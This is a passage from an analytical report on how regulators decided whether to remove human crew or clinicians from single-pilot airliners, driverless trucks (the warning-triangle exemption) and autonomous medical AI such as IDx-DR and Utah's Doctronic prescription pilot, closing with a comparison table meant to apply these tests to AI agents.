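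Without a flight engineer, an airliner still has two people who can each fly it, but if one of the pilots were also removed, the sudden illness of the other could kill everyone on board.

The final report puts the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation at about one in a million for airline pilots aged 55 to 65. Suppose that this is the chance per hour of flight, that it applies to every pilot and that airlines fly 50 million hours a year:

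| Crew | Chance per hour that neither pilot can fly | Expected cases a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two pilots and a flight engineer | 1 in a trillion | 0.00005 |
| Two pilots | 1 in a trillion | 0.00005 |
| One pilot | 1 in a million | 50 |

The figure for two pilots is too low because smoke or contaminated food could affect both. Airlines reduce the food risk by giving them different meals. Even so, losing the second pilot matters far more than losing the engineer did. Solo cruising falls between the two because the other pilot is on board but may need many minutes to be fully able to help.

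An airliner has no safe state that it can reach quickly and hold. A reactor can shut down and a train can brake, though Lac-Mégantic shows that a stopped train is not always safe. An airliner's autopilot can keep it level, but only until the fuel runs out. To become safe it has to land, which means choosing an open airport with a long enough runway, checking the weather, descending through other traffic and stopping. Over an ocean this can take hours. In the hydraulic failure scenario, flying to London for a longer runway would have meant about another hour in a damaged aircraft.

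A single-pilot airliner would therefore have to be able to land itself or be landed by a pilot on the ground. A ground pilot would need a dependable data link. ALPA argues that using ground pilots would save money only if each one covered several aircraft, and cites a NASA experiment in which people had difficulty keeping the problems of different aircraft separate.

Some small aircraft can already choose an airport and land automatically if the pilot collapses. An airliner could carry a similar system, but it would have to work even if other equipment had already failed when the pilot collapsed. A system reliable enough to replace the second pilot in those conditions would also weaken the case for keeping the first. Thomas Edwards of NASA, whom ATI cites, asked whether one pilot is simply "a logical stepping stone on the way to zero pilots".

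## Driverless trucks and the warning triangles

Unlike an airliner, a truck in trouble can pull over and stop, so developers of driverless trucks treat being stopped off the road as the truck's safe fallback state. But other drivers can still run into it, so US rules require the driver of a stopped truck to switch on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out warning devices, usually three reflective triangles. According to Truck Parts and Service's *FMCSA denies exemption request for autonomous trucks*, one goes on the traffic side of the truck, one 100 feet behind it, and one 100 feet ahead.

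A truck with nobody on board cannot set out warning triangles. The triangle rule does not mention crew size, but in practice it came close to requiring at least one person on board.

### How a minor duty kept a driver in the cab

In 2018 the US Department of Transportation announced that its truck safety agency, the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), would no longer assume that the driver of a commercial vehicle is human or on board. But the triangle rule still applied, and software cannot place a triangle 100 feet down the road. Reason magazine calls the rule a "de facto requirement for human drivers" in *Will Democrats End New Hampshire's Seat Belt Freedom?*.

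A company might have complied by stationing people along the route, if the FMCSA had let them place the triangles instead of a driver. Dallas and Houston are about 240 miles apart, and a car at 60 miles an hour covers 10 miles in the ten minutes allowed. Assuming no traffic delays, the company would need a post every 20 miles, or 12 posts, and 60 people to staff them at five per post. Ten trucks running around the clock need only about 50 drivers, so the posts would cost more than the drivers. A fleet of 1,000 trucks would need 5,000 drivers but still only 60 people for the triangles. The rule was a much bigger obstacle to the first few driverless trucks than it would be to a large fleet.

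### The request for lights on the cab

Waymo and Aurora, which develop self-driving vehicles, asked the FMCSA for a five-year exemption, and the agency published their request in March 2023 (FMCSA, 2023). They wanted to replace the warning triangles with flashing amber lights mounted on the cab above the side mirrors, facing forwards and backwards. The exemption would cover trucks with Level 4 automation, which drive themselves within a defined set of roads and conditions and don't need a person to take over.

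The FMCSA may grant an exemption only if the result would likely be at least as safe as following the rule. The NRC's staff guidance uses a similar test, but Congress wrote the FMCSA's into statute, so the agency can't choose a looser one.

Waymo and Aurora had to show only that the beacons would warn people as well as triangles do, not that their software drove as safely as a person. During the public comment period, several truck safety groups complained that no performance standards existed for automated trucks. The FMCSA was working on a separate rule for such trucks but had not finished it. The one federal decision that could have kept a driver in the cab therefore did not address the software's safety, the most important question about removing the driver.

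### What the visibility studies found

The companies submitted one study each. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation* (2024), the agency's decision on the request, describes both.

Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test 48 drivers on a closed track, half by day and half by night. The drivers came upon a stopped truck marked with either beacons or warning triangles. The truck was on the shoulder, in their own lane, or on the shoulder after a curve. The researchers concluded that participants preferred the beacons, but among those who answered a question about which device better signalled a stopped truck, 8 out of 10 chose the triangles. In daylight after the curve, 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck with beacons, and 12 of 12 did so with triangles.

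Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used the truck's sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. It tested beacons for eight minutes and then triangles for eight minutes at each of four places: a straight stretch, a left curve, a right curve and just past a hilltop. It ran these tests both by day and by night, so they covered eight settings and took a little over two hours in total. Overall, the share of motorists who responded was 2.75 percent higher with the beacons than with the triangles, but it was lower in five of the eight settings.

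These samples are too small to show much. If both devices were equally visible and three of the 24 daytime drivers missed the truck after the curve by chance, all three would be in the beacon group about 11 percent of the time. The FMCSA called the beacons' result there "significantly worse", which is too strong for a gap that chance could easily produce. If the devices were equally good, the beacons would still do worse in at least five of eight settings more than a third of the time. But the companies had to show that the beacons were as good, and a dozen drivers are too few to show that. Even if all 12 had noticed the beacons, the true miss rate could be as high as 22 percent by the formula used for NuScale's trials.

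### Why the FMCSA refused

The FMCSA denied the exemption in December 2024. It had received 51 comments, of which 25 supported the request, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. Supporters included truck makers, freight companies and a national police organisation. Among the opponents were transport unions and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their trucks.

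The agency's most convincing criticism was that neither study measured how motorists react to a stopped truck with no warning device. Many drivers probably move over when they see a truck on the shoulder, whether or not it has a warning device. If so, a study that compares beacons with triangles will find them about equally good even if neither helps.

The agency also worried about where the beacons were placed. A triangle stands 100 feet behind the truck, while a beacon on the cab is roughly 60 feet ahead of the back of the trailer. If a motorist at 65 miles an hour notices either device from the same distance, the triangle gives about 1.7 seconds more warning. Near a curve or the top of a hill, a driver can put a triangle up to 500 feet back, where it gives nearly six seconds more. A bright light high on the cab may be visible from farther away on a straight road, but not if a hillside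 blocks it. Aurora's study did include curves, but the speed limit at one of them appeared to be 75 miles an hour, so that curve cannot have been sharp.

A person also switched on the beacons in both studies, so the tests gave no evidence that the automated system would stop the truck properly and turn on the beacons in time.

Finally, the request was very broad. It covered unnamed companies across the country and any arrangement of lights "of similar effectiveness", and each company could have judged that effectiveness for itself. The FMCSA invited the applicants to reapply with a better-defined device, named operators and specific locations.

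The FMCSA assessed the beacons less fairly on timing. Beacons can come on at once, while a driver has up to ten minutes to set out triangles. At the traffic level in Aurora's study, more than 500 vehicles would pass in those ten minutes with only the truck's hazard lights to warn them. The companies argued that beacons are faster, but the FMCSA answered that the companies had not shown how quickly an automated truck would turn them on.

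The agency also gave no weight to the danger of walking along a busy road with a triangle, because the exempted trucks would normally have no driver to protect. This seems wrong. Without the exemption, many of those trucks would keep a driver, who would have to get out and place the triangles when the truck broke down, so that danger is part of the risk of following the rule.

### From a lawsuit to a five-year exemption

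Aurora continued without Waymo, which had turned its attention to robotaxis. In January 2025 Aurora sued the transportation department, the FMCSA and their leaders, according to CDLLife's *Aurora granted exemption from reflective triangles for autonomous trucks*. It called the denial "arbitrary" and "capricious", SlashGear reports in *This Obscure Law Could Slow Autonomous Trucking To A Crawl*. Those words are the legal standard for overturning a US agency's decision. Aurora dropped the case before any court ruled on the claim, when the FMCSA, under a new administration, gave it a temporary waiver. Aurora announced this on 9 October 2025 in *An Update on Warning Beacons*.

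The waiver took effect the next day and lasted three months, the longest the law allows. Under FMCSA's *Waiver of Warning Device Requirements* (2025), the agency would reissue it unless Aurora broke the terms or a safety problem emerged. Other companies could use it too. The January 2026 reissue, published under the same title, required them to certify that they had the beacons and could meet the terms, then wait for an acknowledgement or one business day, whichever came first. The waivers excluded tank vehicles and trucks pulling two or three trailers, and companies had to report crashes while the beacons were on or should have been, according to PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Trucks Get Flashing Light Pass from Feds?*.

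The FMCSA must ask for public comment before it grants an exemption, but not before it grants a waiver. It reissued the waiver three times, so the beacons were in use for about six months before the agency asked for comment, in April 2026, on Aurora's application for a new five-year exemption (FMCSA, *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation*, 2026).

During the first three months, 34 of Aurora's trucks drove more than 500,000 miles and used the beacons for nearly ten hours in total. Aurora reported no faults and no collisions while the trucks were stopped with the beacons on, according to Overdrive's *Autonomous trucking firms want warning-device waiver extension*.

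This is useful evidence that the lights work, but it provides almost no evidence about whether motorists see them in time. With no collisions in ten hours, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is about 3/10 per hour, or one collision for every three hours and twenty minutes stopped. Nobody thinks the true rate is anywhere near that high, but ten hours is too short to rule it out. The half-million miles add little evidence because the beacons were off for nearly all of them.

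A larger fleet would produce much better data. Aurora expects thousands of trucks to operate under the exemption within five years. If 3,000 trucks each drove 150,000 miles a year and stopped as often as the first 34, they would use their beacons for about 9,000 hours a year. A year without a collision would lower the upper bound to one collision per 3,000 hours.

The FMCSA granted the exemption from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Cruz (2026), in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*, lists its main conditions, several of which deal with the objections of 2024:

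| Objection in 2024 | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Loose description of the beacons | Set mounting points and brightness |
| No evidence on electrical failure | Redundant power sources |
| No evidence that automation would light the beacons in time | Beacons on within five minutes |
| Evidence from only a few places | Use only where the company has validated the truck's automation |
| Open to unnamed companies | Other companies must notify the FMCSA and show that they comply |
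| Curves and hills may hide the cab | None listed |

Companies must also report every year and tell the FMCSA within five days about certain crashes. They may not carry passengers or hazardous materials under the exemption. It is unclear whether the exemption covers the tank vehicles and multiple trailers that Aurora wanted to add.

OOIDA objected that the evidence still covered too few kinds of weather, light, traffic and road. The FMCSA answered that Aurora's studies and test data, together with the new conditions, were enough to establish equivalent safety. The agency now also saw a benefit in nobody having to carry triangles into traffic.

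The new conditions make the beacons more reliable and easier to inspect, which addresses a large part of the problem in 2024. They do much less to ensure that a motorist coming round a bend will notice the beacons, and here the FMCSA seems to have accepted weaker evidence than it demanded two years earlier. The annual reports could make up for this if the agency is willing to change the exemption when they show a problem.

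Even with the exemption, there is still no federal test of the driving itself. In September 2026 the transportation department published a strategy that includes plans for driverless-truck regulations and federal safety standards (Lockridge, 2026, *What DOT’s AV Strategy Means for Trucking*).

### An observer at the truck maker's request

Aurora had started driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston around the beginning of May 2025, five months before it had the waiver. Texas did not require a permit for driverless trucks at the time, but within weeks a person was back in the driver's seat.

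PACCAR, which made the trucks, had asked for an observer on board. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said this was because the trucks contained some prototype parts. Aurora said its own testing showed no need for an observer, but it agreed. The observer did not drive, and the software remained responsible for everything, including pulling over. The observer was therefore not a human in the loop, although someone in the cab could put out warning triangles or talk to a police officer.

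PACCAR was stricter here than either the state or the federal government. It had good reasons to be, because it knew its own parts and might share the blame for a crash. A manufacturer can also insist on a precaution without proving it is necessary, whereas an agency may have to defend it in court. But this oversight depends on a private agreement, so PACCAR did not have to publish its evidence or say what would persuade it to drop the request, and Aurora could look for another supplier.

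Aurora was probably still carrying the observers during the first waiver, so its ten-hour record with the beacons may be weak evidence about stops with an empty cab.

In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of driverless trucks, based on a model from a different maker, International. Aurora had planned to run them without observers. Roush, the engineering company that fits Aurora's equipment, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

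### The driver's other small duties

Triangles are only one of several jobs that fall to truck drivers because they happen to be there. Nobody has made a public list of them like NuScale's list of its advisor's tasks, and companies' arrangements differ, but the main duties are roughly as follows:

| Duty | What a driver does | Who does it without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Checks brakes, tyres and lights before setting out | Technicians at the terminal |
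| Cargo | Checks the load before leaving, within 50 miles and at intervals after that | Loaders or terminal staff before departure, and nobody on the road |
| Stopped truck | Sets out triangles within ten minutes | The automated system, using beacons |
| Police | Pulls over, shows documents and answers questions | The automated system pulls over, and remote staff answer by telephone |
| Crash | Stops, calls for help and assists the injured | The automated system stops, and remote staff call for help, but nobody gives first aid |

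Inspection is the easiest of the driver's duties to hand over. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors and industry representatives, has designed a stricter inspection for driverless trucks, which specially trained staff carry out before the truck leaves. These staff may well do it better than a tired driver would. But a driver can also smell burning brakes during the trip, so a driverless truck needs sensors for faults that develop on the road.

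The rule on cargo could easily have become another rule that indirectly requires a person on board. A driver must check the load again within the first 50 miles, and then at least every 150 miles or three hours. If the truck has no one on board, someone has to meet it along the way to do this. The rule makes an exception for sealed trailers that the driver has orders not to open, so a driverless truck can carry sealed boxes from Dallas to Houston without a new exemption. An open trailer of steel pipes would still need the checks, because the straps can work loose.

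Companies give the police telephone numbers and written guides to their trucks. This works for a routine stop if the officer knows whom to call and the connection holds. It works less well after a serious crash, when rescuers need to know immediately whether the truck might move or what is leaking from it.

Texas law makes the automated vehicle or any human operator responsible for the duties that follow a crash, including reasonable help for the injured. A driverless truck can call an ambulance, but it has no substitute for a driver who could stop someone's bleeding or pull them out of a burning car. Another motorist will probably stop on a busy highway, but on an empty road at night the truck driver may have been the only person within miles who could help.

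## Medical AI allowed to decide without a doctor

Medical regulators have had to judge the automated decision itself, whereas the FMCSA could let Aurora replace warning triangles with lights without deciding how well its software drives. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and decides whether a person with diabetes should see an eye doctor. It was the first AI that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image. In January 2026 Utah let an AI from a company called Doctronic renew prescriptions, with doctors checking every decision at first and only a sample later. The FDA had results from a controlled trial before it authorised IDx-DR, but Utah is collecting most of its evidence while patients use the product.

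### A yes-or-no question about the eye

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that more than 24,000 Americans lose vision from it each year, and that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. IDx-DR lets patients have the exam at the clinic where they already go for diabetes care.

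A member of the clinic's staff takes two photographs of each eye. The program checks whether the pictures are good enough and prompts the staff member to retake them if they aren't. It then scans them for signs of retinopathy, such as small haemorrhages, and reports whether the patient has more than a mild case. Patients who do should see an eye doctor, and the rest need another check in a year.

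Referral is the program's safe fallback. A healthy patient sent to an eye doctor loses some time and money but is unlikely to get unnecessary treatment, because the doctor examines the eye first.

The FDA authorised the program only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial also excluded people with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had received retinal surgery, laser treatment or injections into the eye. If clinic staff ask about these things, many of the patients who most need a doctor's judgement never reach the AI.

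### The trial before the authorisation

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care clinics in 2017. IDx, which makes the AI, paid for it. The clinic staff who took the photographs had never photographed eyes and got four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider, better pictures of the same eyes and scanned the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers graded the photographs without seeing the AI's answers. An outside firm kept the software locked so that IDx could not adjust it during the trial.

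The company had discussed its targets with the FDA in advance:

| Measure | What it means | Target | Result | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Share of people with the disease whom the AI flags | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | Share of people without it whom the AI clears | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The true sensitivity could be slightly below the target, since the range extends down to 81.8 percent. Statistically, the trial only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 percent and a specificity below 77.5 percent, which it did comfortably. The trial took place in real clinics, which matters because an almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97 percent on a laboratory set of images.

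These targets are fixed numbers, unlike the equivalent-safety tests for trains and trucks, so IDx did not have to show that its program was as good as a doctor. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who looked directly into the eye found only 33, 34 or 73 percent of cases, as defined by the same grading scale. The comparison favors the AI, but it is not a fair one because those doctors examined different patients.

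### Missed cases and needless referrals

Among the 819 people with complete results, the AI missed 25 of the 198 who had the disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who did not. For any group of 1,000 patients:

missed cases = 1,000 × share with the disease × (1 − sensitivity)

wrong referrals = 1,000 × share without the disease × (1 − specificity)

Partway through, the trial began recruiting people with poorly controlled diabetes to get enough cases. Without these extra recruits, 97 of 500 people (about 19 percent) had the disease, which is probably closer to the rate in an ordinary clinic. The table gives figures with and without the extra recruits, using the trial's corrected specificity of 90.7 percent for the latter.

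| Per 1,000 patients with readable pictures | Everyone in the trial | Without the extra high-risk recruits |
|---|---|---|
| Have more than mild retinopathy | 242 | 194 |
| Correctly referred | 211 | 170 |
| Missed | 31 | 24 |
| Wrongly referred | 79 | 75 |
| Correctly cleared | 679 | 731 |

Most of the missed cases were not urgent. Based on the photographs alone, 38 people had disease that threatened their sight, and the AI caught 37 of them. With the retinal scans included, there were 51 such people and the AI caught 47, so it missed about five for every 1,000 people in the trial.

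The program could not read the pictures of another 33 people, about 39 per 1,000. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic that sent such patients home instead of referring them would miss about 12 more cases per 1,000.

Even though it misses 24 cases, the AI could find more than eye doctors do, because many patients never have an eye examination. If eye doctors saw half of 1,000 patients and never made a mistake, they would find about 97 of the 194 cases, while the AI would find 170 if it tested everybody. A patient whom the AI misses can be tested again a year later, though it may well miss the same eye again for the same reason.

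An eye doctor also looks for diseases other than retinopathy. Eleven people in the trial had an enlarged optic disc cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the AI did not flag six of them. It also did not flag 13 of the 26 people with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. These were not errors by the trial's standard, because the program was not being tested on those diseases. But a patient told that the test found nothing may skip the eye examination that would have found them.

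### What happened in ordinary clinics

A Dutch study tested IDx-DR on patients with type 2 diabetes in the Hoorn region. According to the review *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, its sensitivity was 91 percent by one grading standard and 68 percent by another, while specificity was about 85 percent by both. The standards use different thresholds for referable disease, so the AI's results look good or mediocre depending on which one a regulator chooses.

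By the standard on which the program did worse, the published figures imply that roughly 8 percent of the Dutch patients had referable disease. Per 1,000 patients, the program would miss about 25 cases and wrongly refer about 130 people. The number of missed cases is almost the same as in the American trial, where sensitivity was much higher but more patients were ill. A regulator that looked only at that number could fail to notice that the program found a much smaller share of the cases among the Dutch patients.

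IDx-DR, made by Digital Diagnostics, is now called LumineticsCore, according to the review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*. The company says more than 1,000 clinics have used it. A competitor, EyeArt, received FDA clearance in 2020. It has a sensitivity of 96 percent and a specificity of 88 percent, according to *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease*.

That last figure comes from *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a 2026 review. It also reports that the maker accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use the program, an arrangement the review calls exceptional. The arrangement makes sense because a family doctor who cannot read retinal photographs cannot catch the AI's mistakes. The maker knows roughly how often the program makes mistakes, can insure against them, and has a reason to keep clinics from using it on the wrong patients.

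### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

The Utah legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it the power to suspend particular rules for companies that want to test AI. The office's agreement with Doctronic is public as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), although both sides signed it in October 2025.

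Only licensed professionals may authorise a prescription, but under the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It also promises not to discipline a doctor whose name appears on such a renewal if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. The agreement leaves other laws in force, and patients can still sue. Federal law doesn't let AI programs prescribe either, but according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

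Doctronic may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a new drug or change a treatment. The original list has 192 drugs, from vitamins and antihistamines to common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances and injections, but includes blood thinners, which can cause dangerous bleeding.

To renew a prescription, a patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI compares the prescription with records from Surescripts, a network that tracks what pharmacies have dispensed. It then asks about the drug's purpose, effectiveness and side effects, and about the patient's allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. It approves the renewal if the answers fit the guidelines and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any time.

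Passing a case to a doctor is the safe choice here too, but it has worse consequences than an extra eye appointment. A patient who has run out of blood pressure pills may go without them until the doctor responds. An AI that is too cautious can also cause harm, so a sensible threshold is harder to set than it was for IDx-DR.

### From every case to one in ten

The agreement removes the doctors' review in three phases:

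| Phase | Cases | When a doctor reviews them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, every case |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Afterwards, every case |
| 3 | Everyone after that | Afterwards, 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

In phase 1 a doctor can still stop a bad renewal, but in phase 2 a patient may have taken the wrong drug before a doctor sees the case. The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety before it moves on, and the agreement lists benchmarks such as how often doctors agree with the AI. But it doesn't set a pass mark for any of them, so the state and the company can decide what is good enough after they have seen the results.

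Even if the AI made no serious error in 250 cases, its error rate could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, by the formula used for NuScale's trials. Sampling in phase 3 is also a poor way to find rare mistakes. If the AI handles 10,000 renewals a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous, a 5 percent sample would miss all ten dangerous renewals in about 60 percent of months, and a 10 percent sample would miss them all in about 35 percent. Sampling works much better if a software update suddenly makes the AI wrong in 2 percent of cases, because reviewers would then see at least ten errors in a typical month.

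Doctronic must also send the state a monthly report with the numbers of approvals and refusals, the rate of agreement with doctors, complaints, and any harm it learns of. A patient who has a bleed may go to a hospital that never contacts Doctronic, so a report of no harm is reassuring only if somebody has looked for harm. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason.

### What the first months showed

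The state went ahead partly because, in company data, Doctronic's treatment plans matched doctors' in 99.2 percent of 500 urgent-care cases, according to Medical Economics (2026). Those cases came from video consultations, so they are weak evidence that Doctronic can judge whether a patient should stay on a heart drug they have taken for years.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* has since reported more relevant data from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed 91 percent of the time. When the first doctor wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case. In 97 percent of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

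Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI would pass 280 to a doctor and recommend renewal for the other 720. The first doctor would hold back about 65 of those renewals, and about 22 would satisfy neither doctor.

The way the 97 percent figure was calculated favors the AI. A second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts, so the second review could raise the AI's score but never lower it. It would be fairer to also send a second doctor some of the cases where the first agreed with the AI. In its *Healthcare AI* slides, the state of Utah told its medical board that reviewers agree with the AI as often as with each other. If so, much of the disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors, but agreement doesn't show that a decision was correct, since both doctors can be wrong.

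About three months into the pilot, Utah had received no reports of serious incidents, according to the state Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The company rated the AI's disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who deliberately tried to mislead the AI found possible weaknesses, which the state thought unlikely to harm typical users. The state did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

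Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July 2026, though the company expected full automation soon. Either the pilot had not reached 250 patients by then, or the state had not yet let it move to the next stage.

### What the reviewing doctor cannot see

The doctors in the pilot judge each renewal on the information the AI gathered. If a hospital stopped a drug last month but the old prescription still looks active, and the patient doesn't mention it, the AI and the doctor may both wrongly approve the renewal. Their agreement would then count as evidence that the AI is safe.

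A full medical record can show failing kidneys, a new pregnancy or a recent hospital stay, while a dispensing record shows only which drugs the patient collected. In its *Policy Memorandum* of 6 May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered requiring access to the full record, or a free video appointment if there was none. It recommended instead that Doctronic encourage patients to accept one or the other and record why any refuse.

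The memo's main argument was that ordinary renewals are often no better informed. Busy clinics approve them in batches, and Utah pharmacists may already give an emergency refill based on their own records. About 22 percent of Utah adults have no regular primary care provider, so a strict requirement could exclude the people who most need the service. The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed.

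This amounts to an equivalent-safety test with a rather low baseline. The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot is meant for.

The memo argues that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory tests, yet it proposes blood tests for several drugs on the list, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the diuretic chlorthalidone. It also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. Flecainide had passed a review of the list by clinical experts before the launch. The later slides report that the state has removed one drug (presumably flecainide), tightened the requirements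 for medical records and started an outside evaluation.

### Who answers for a bad renewal

Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and the company says this holds the AI to the same legal standard as a doctor, according to Fortune (2026). But Doctronic's terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Even a policy worth millions would be little help to a patient if the company could enforce that limit.

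The state's memo proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals under the pilot. The state has since listed changes to the liability terms among its improvements. These changes matter more because the agreement protects the doctor named on the prescription from discipline. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (June 2026) that it was still unclear whether the company would bear the responsibility a doctor normally has, because courts have hardly had to consider the question.

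### The doctors object

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it had started. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical decision, and that patients who renew without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor still approved every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The state offered to review the data with the board and involve it in future decisions.

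That is a good answer for phase 1, but the board mainly worried about renewals without a doctor's assessment, which phase 1 does not allow. In its reply, the state did not promise to delay phase 2 until the board had seen the results, though it could have done so while keeping the pilot running.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine doctors, wrote to the board in June. It argued that agreement with doctors alone does not prove the AI is safe, and wanted independent, peer-reviewed evidence before the state allows autonomous renewals. It also warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. A doctor who sees "approve" before reading the case may agree with the AI more often than one who reads the case first, so some of the 91 percent agreement may come from the AI's influence on the reviewers.

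The objection about agreement rates is correct, even though doctors have a financial interest in keeping this work, as pilots and train drivers do in keeping theirs.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots, covering refills, care plans for pelvic floor therapy and first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, 2026). The state also signed contracts with two large health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health, to test AI tools and report back (Utah News Dispatch, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*, 2026).

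Good results with renewals would be weak evidence that an AI can write first prescriptions well. When Doctronic renews a drug, a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment, and the patient has usually taken the drug without serious harm. An AI that writes the first prescription has none of this to rely on.

The Doctronic agreement was due to end in late October 2026, twelve months after the parties signed it, unless the state granted the one extension the agreement allows. It is unclear whether the state granted the extension or whether the pilot has moved beyond phase 1.

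### Which errors each method can miss

The FDA and Utah asked for different evidence at different times:

| | IDx-DR | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence before launch | Trial of the same task in 900 people | Company study of a different task |
| Pass mark | Set in advance | None in the agreement |
| Standard of comparison | Independent experts with better pictures | Doctors using what the AI collected |
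| Software | Locked during the trial | Company plans regular updates |

A trial like the FDA's can find errors that the AI and an ordinary doctor would both make, because the experts have better information than either. It can miss problems that appear only after launch, such as clinics that use the program on excluded patients, or staff who take worse photographs after the researchers leave. A trial of 900 people also provides little evidence about rare eye diseases.

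Utah's method tests the AI on the patients who actually use it, and can reveal problems that a trial's designers didn't anticipate. But it can miss problems that the reviewing doctors don't know enough to recognize, and harm that appears only after their review. If the company changes the software between phases, the version that later works without doctors may differ from the one they checked.

Utah could fix much of this and still keep the phases. For a random sample of patients, a doctor could take the history independently, with the full medical record and without seeing the AI's recommendation. The state could publish the pass mark before it looks at the results, and repeat the comparison after every major update. It could also check hospital records for patients who used the service, instead of waiting for someone to report a renewal that went wrong.

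## Applying the regulators' tests to AI agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. A general-purpose agent can attempt almost any task a user describes. None of the regulators in the eight cases had to judge such a system, but their decisions rest on a few tests that also make sense for software.

| Case | Request | Evidence | If nobody acts | Time available | Decision | Powers people keep |
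|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NuScale crew | Three operators for twelve reactors | Safety analysis and six simulator trials | Reactors shut down and cool passively | 72 hours in analysed accidents, about 30 to 90 minutes in rarer ones | Accepted in 2021, with conditions | Shut down any reactor, add water |
| Shift technical advisor | No separate engineer on shift | List of reassigned tasks, recordings of the trials | Same as above | Same as above | Accepted in 2021 for NuScale only | A second senior operator can object |
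| Part 53 reactors | Lighter operator rules | Five design criteria | Plant reaches a safe state and stays there | No limit | In force since April 2026 | Immediate shutdown, emergency departure from the licence |
| Part 57 microreactors | Remote or autonomous operation, perhaps with an empty site | Accident dose of at most 1 rem | Reactor must shut down and cool passively | Depends on the design | Proposed in May 2026 | Immediate shutdown from anywhere |
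| Freight trains | One driver, or none | Accident records too thin to compare crews | Train brakes, but a parked one can roll away | Seconds to about an hour | US requires two people, with exceptions; Australia allowed driverless ore trains | Driver or remote staff can intervene |
| Airliners | One pilot awake during cruise | Simulator studies with 14 crews | Autopilot flies until the fuel runs out | As little as 15 seconds | EASA found safety unproven | Both pilots can take over |
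| Driverless trucks | Lights in place of warning triangles | Two visibility studies, then ten hours of use | Truck stops off the road | Minutes | Refused in 2024, granted in 2026 | Remote staff talk to police and call for help |
| Medical AI | Diagnosis or prescription renewal without a doctor | Trial of 900 people for the eye test, company data for renewals | Patient waits for a doctor | Usually months for eyes, as long as the pills last for renewals | Eye test authorised, renewals in a pilot | Doctors take referrals, Utah can end the pilot |

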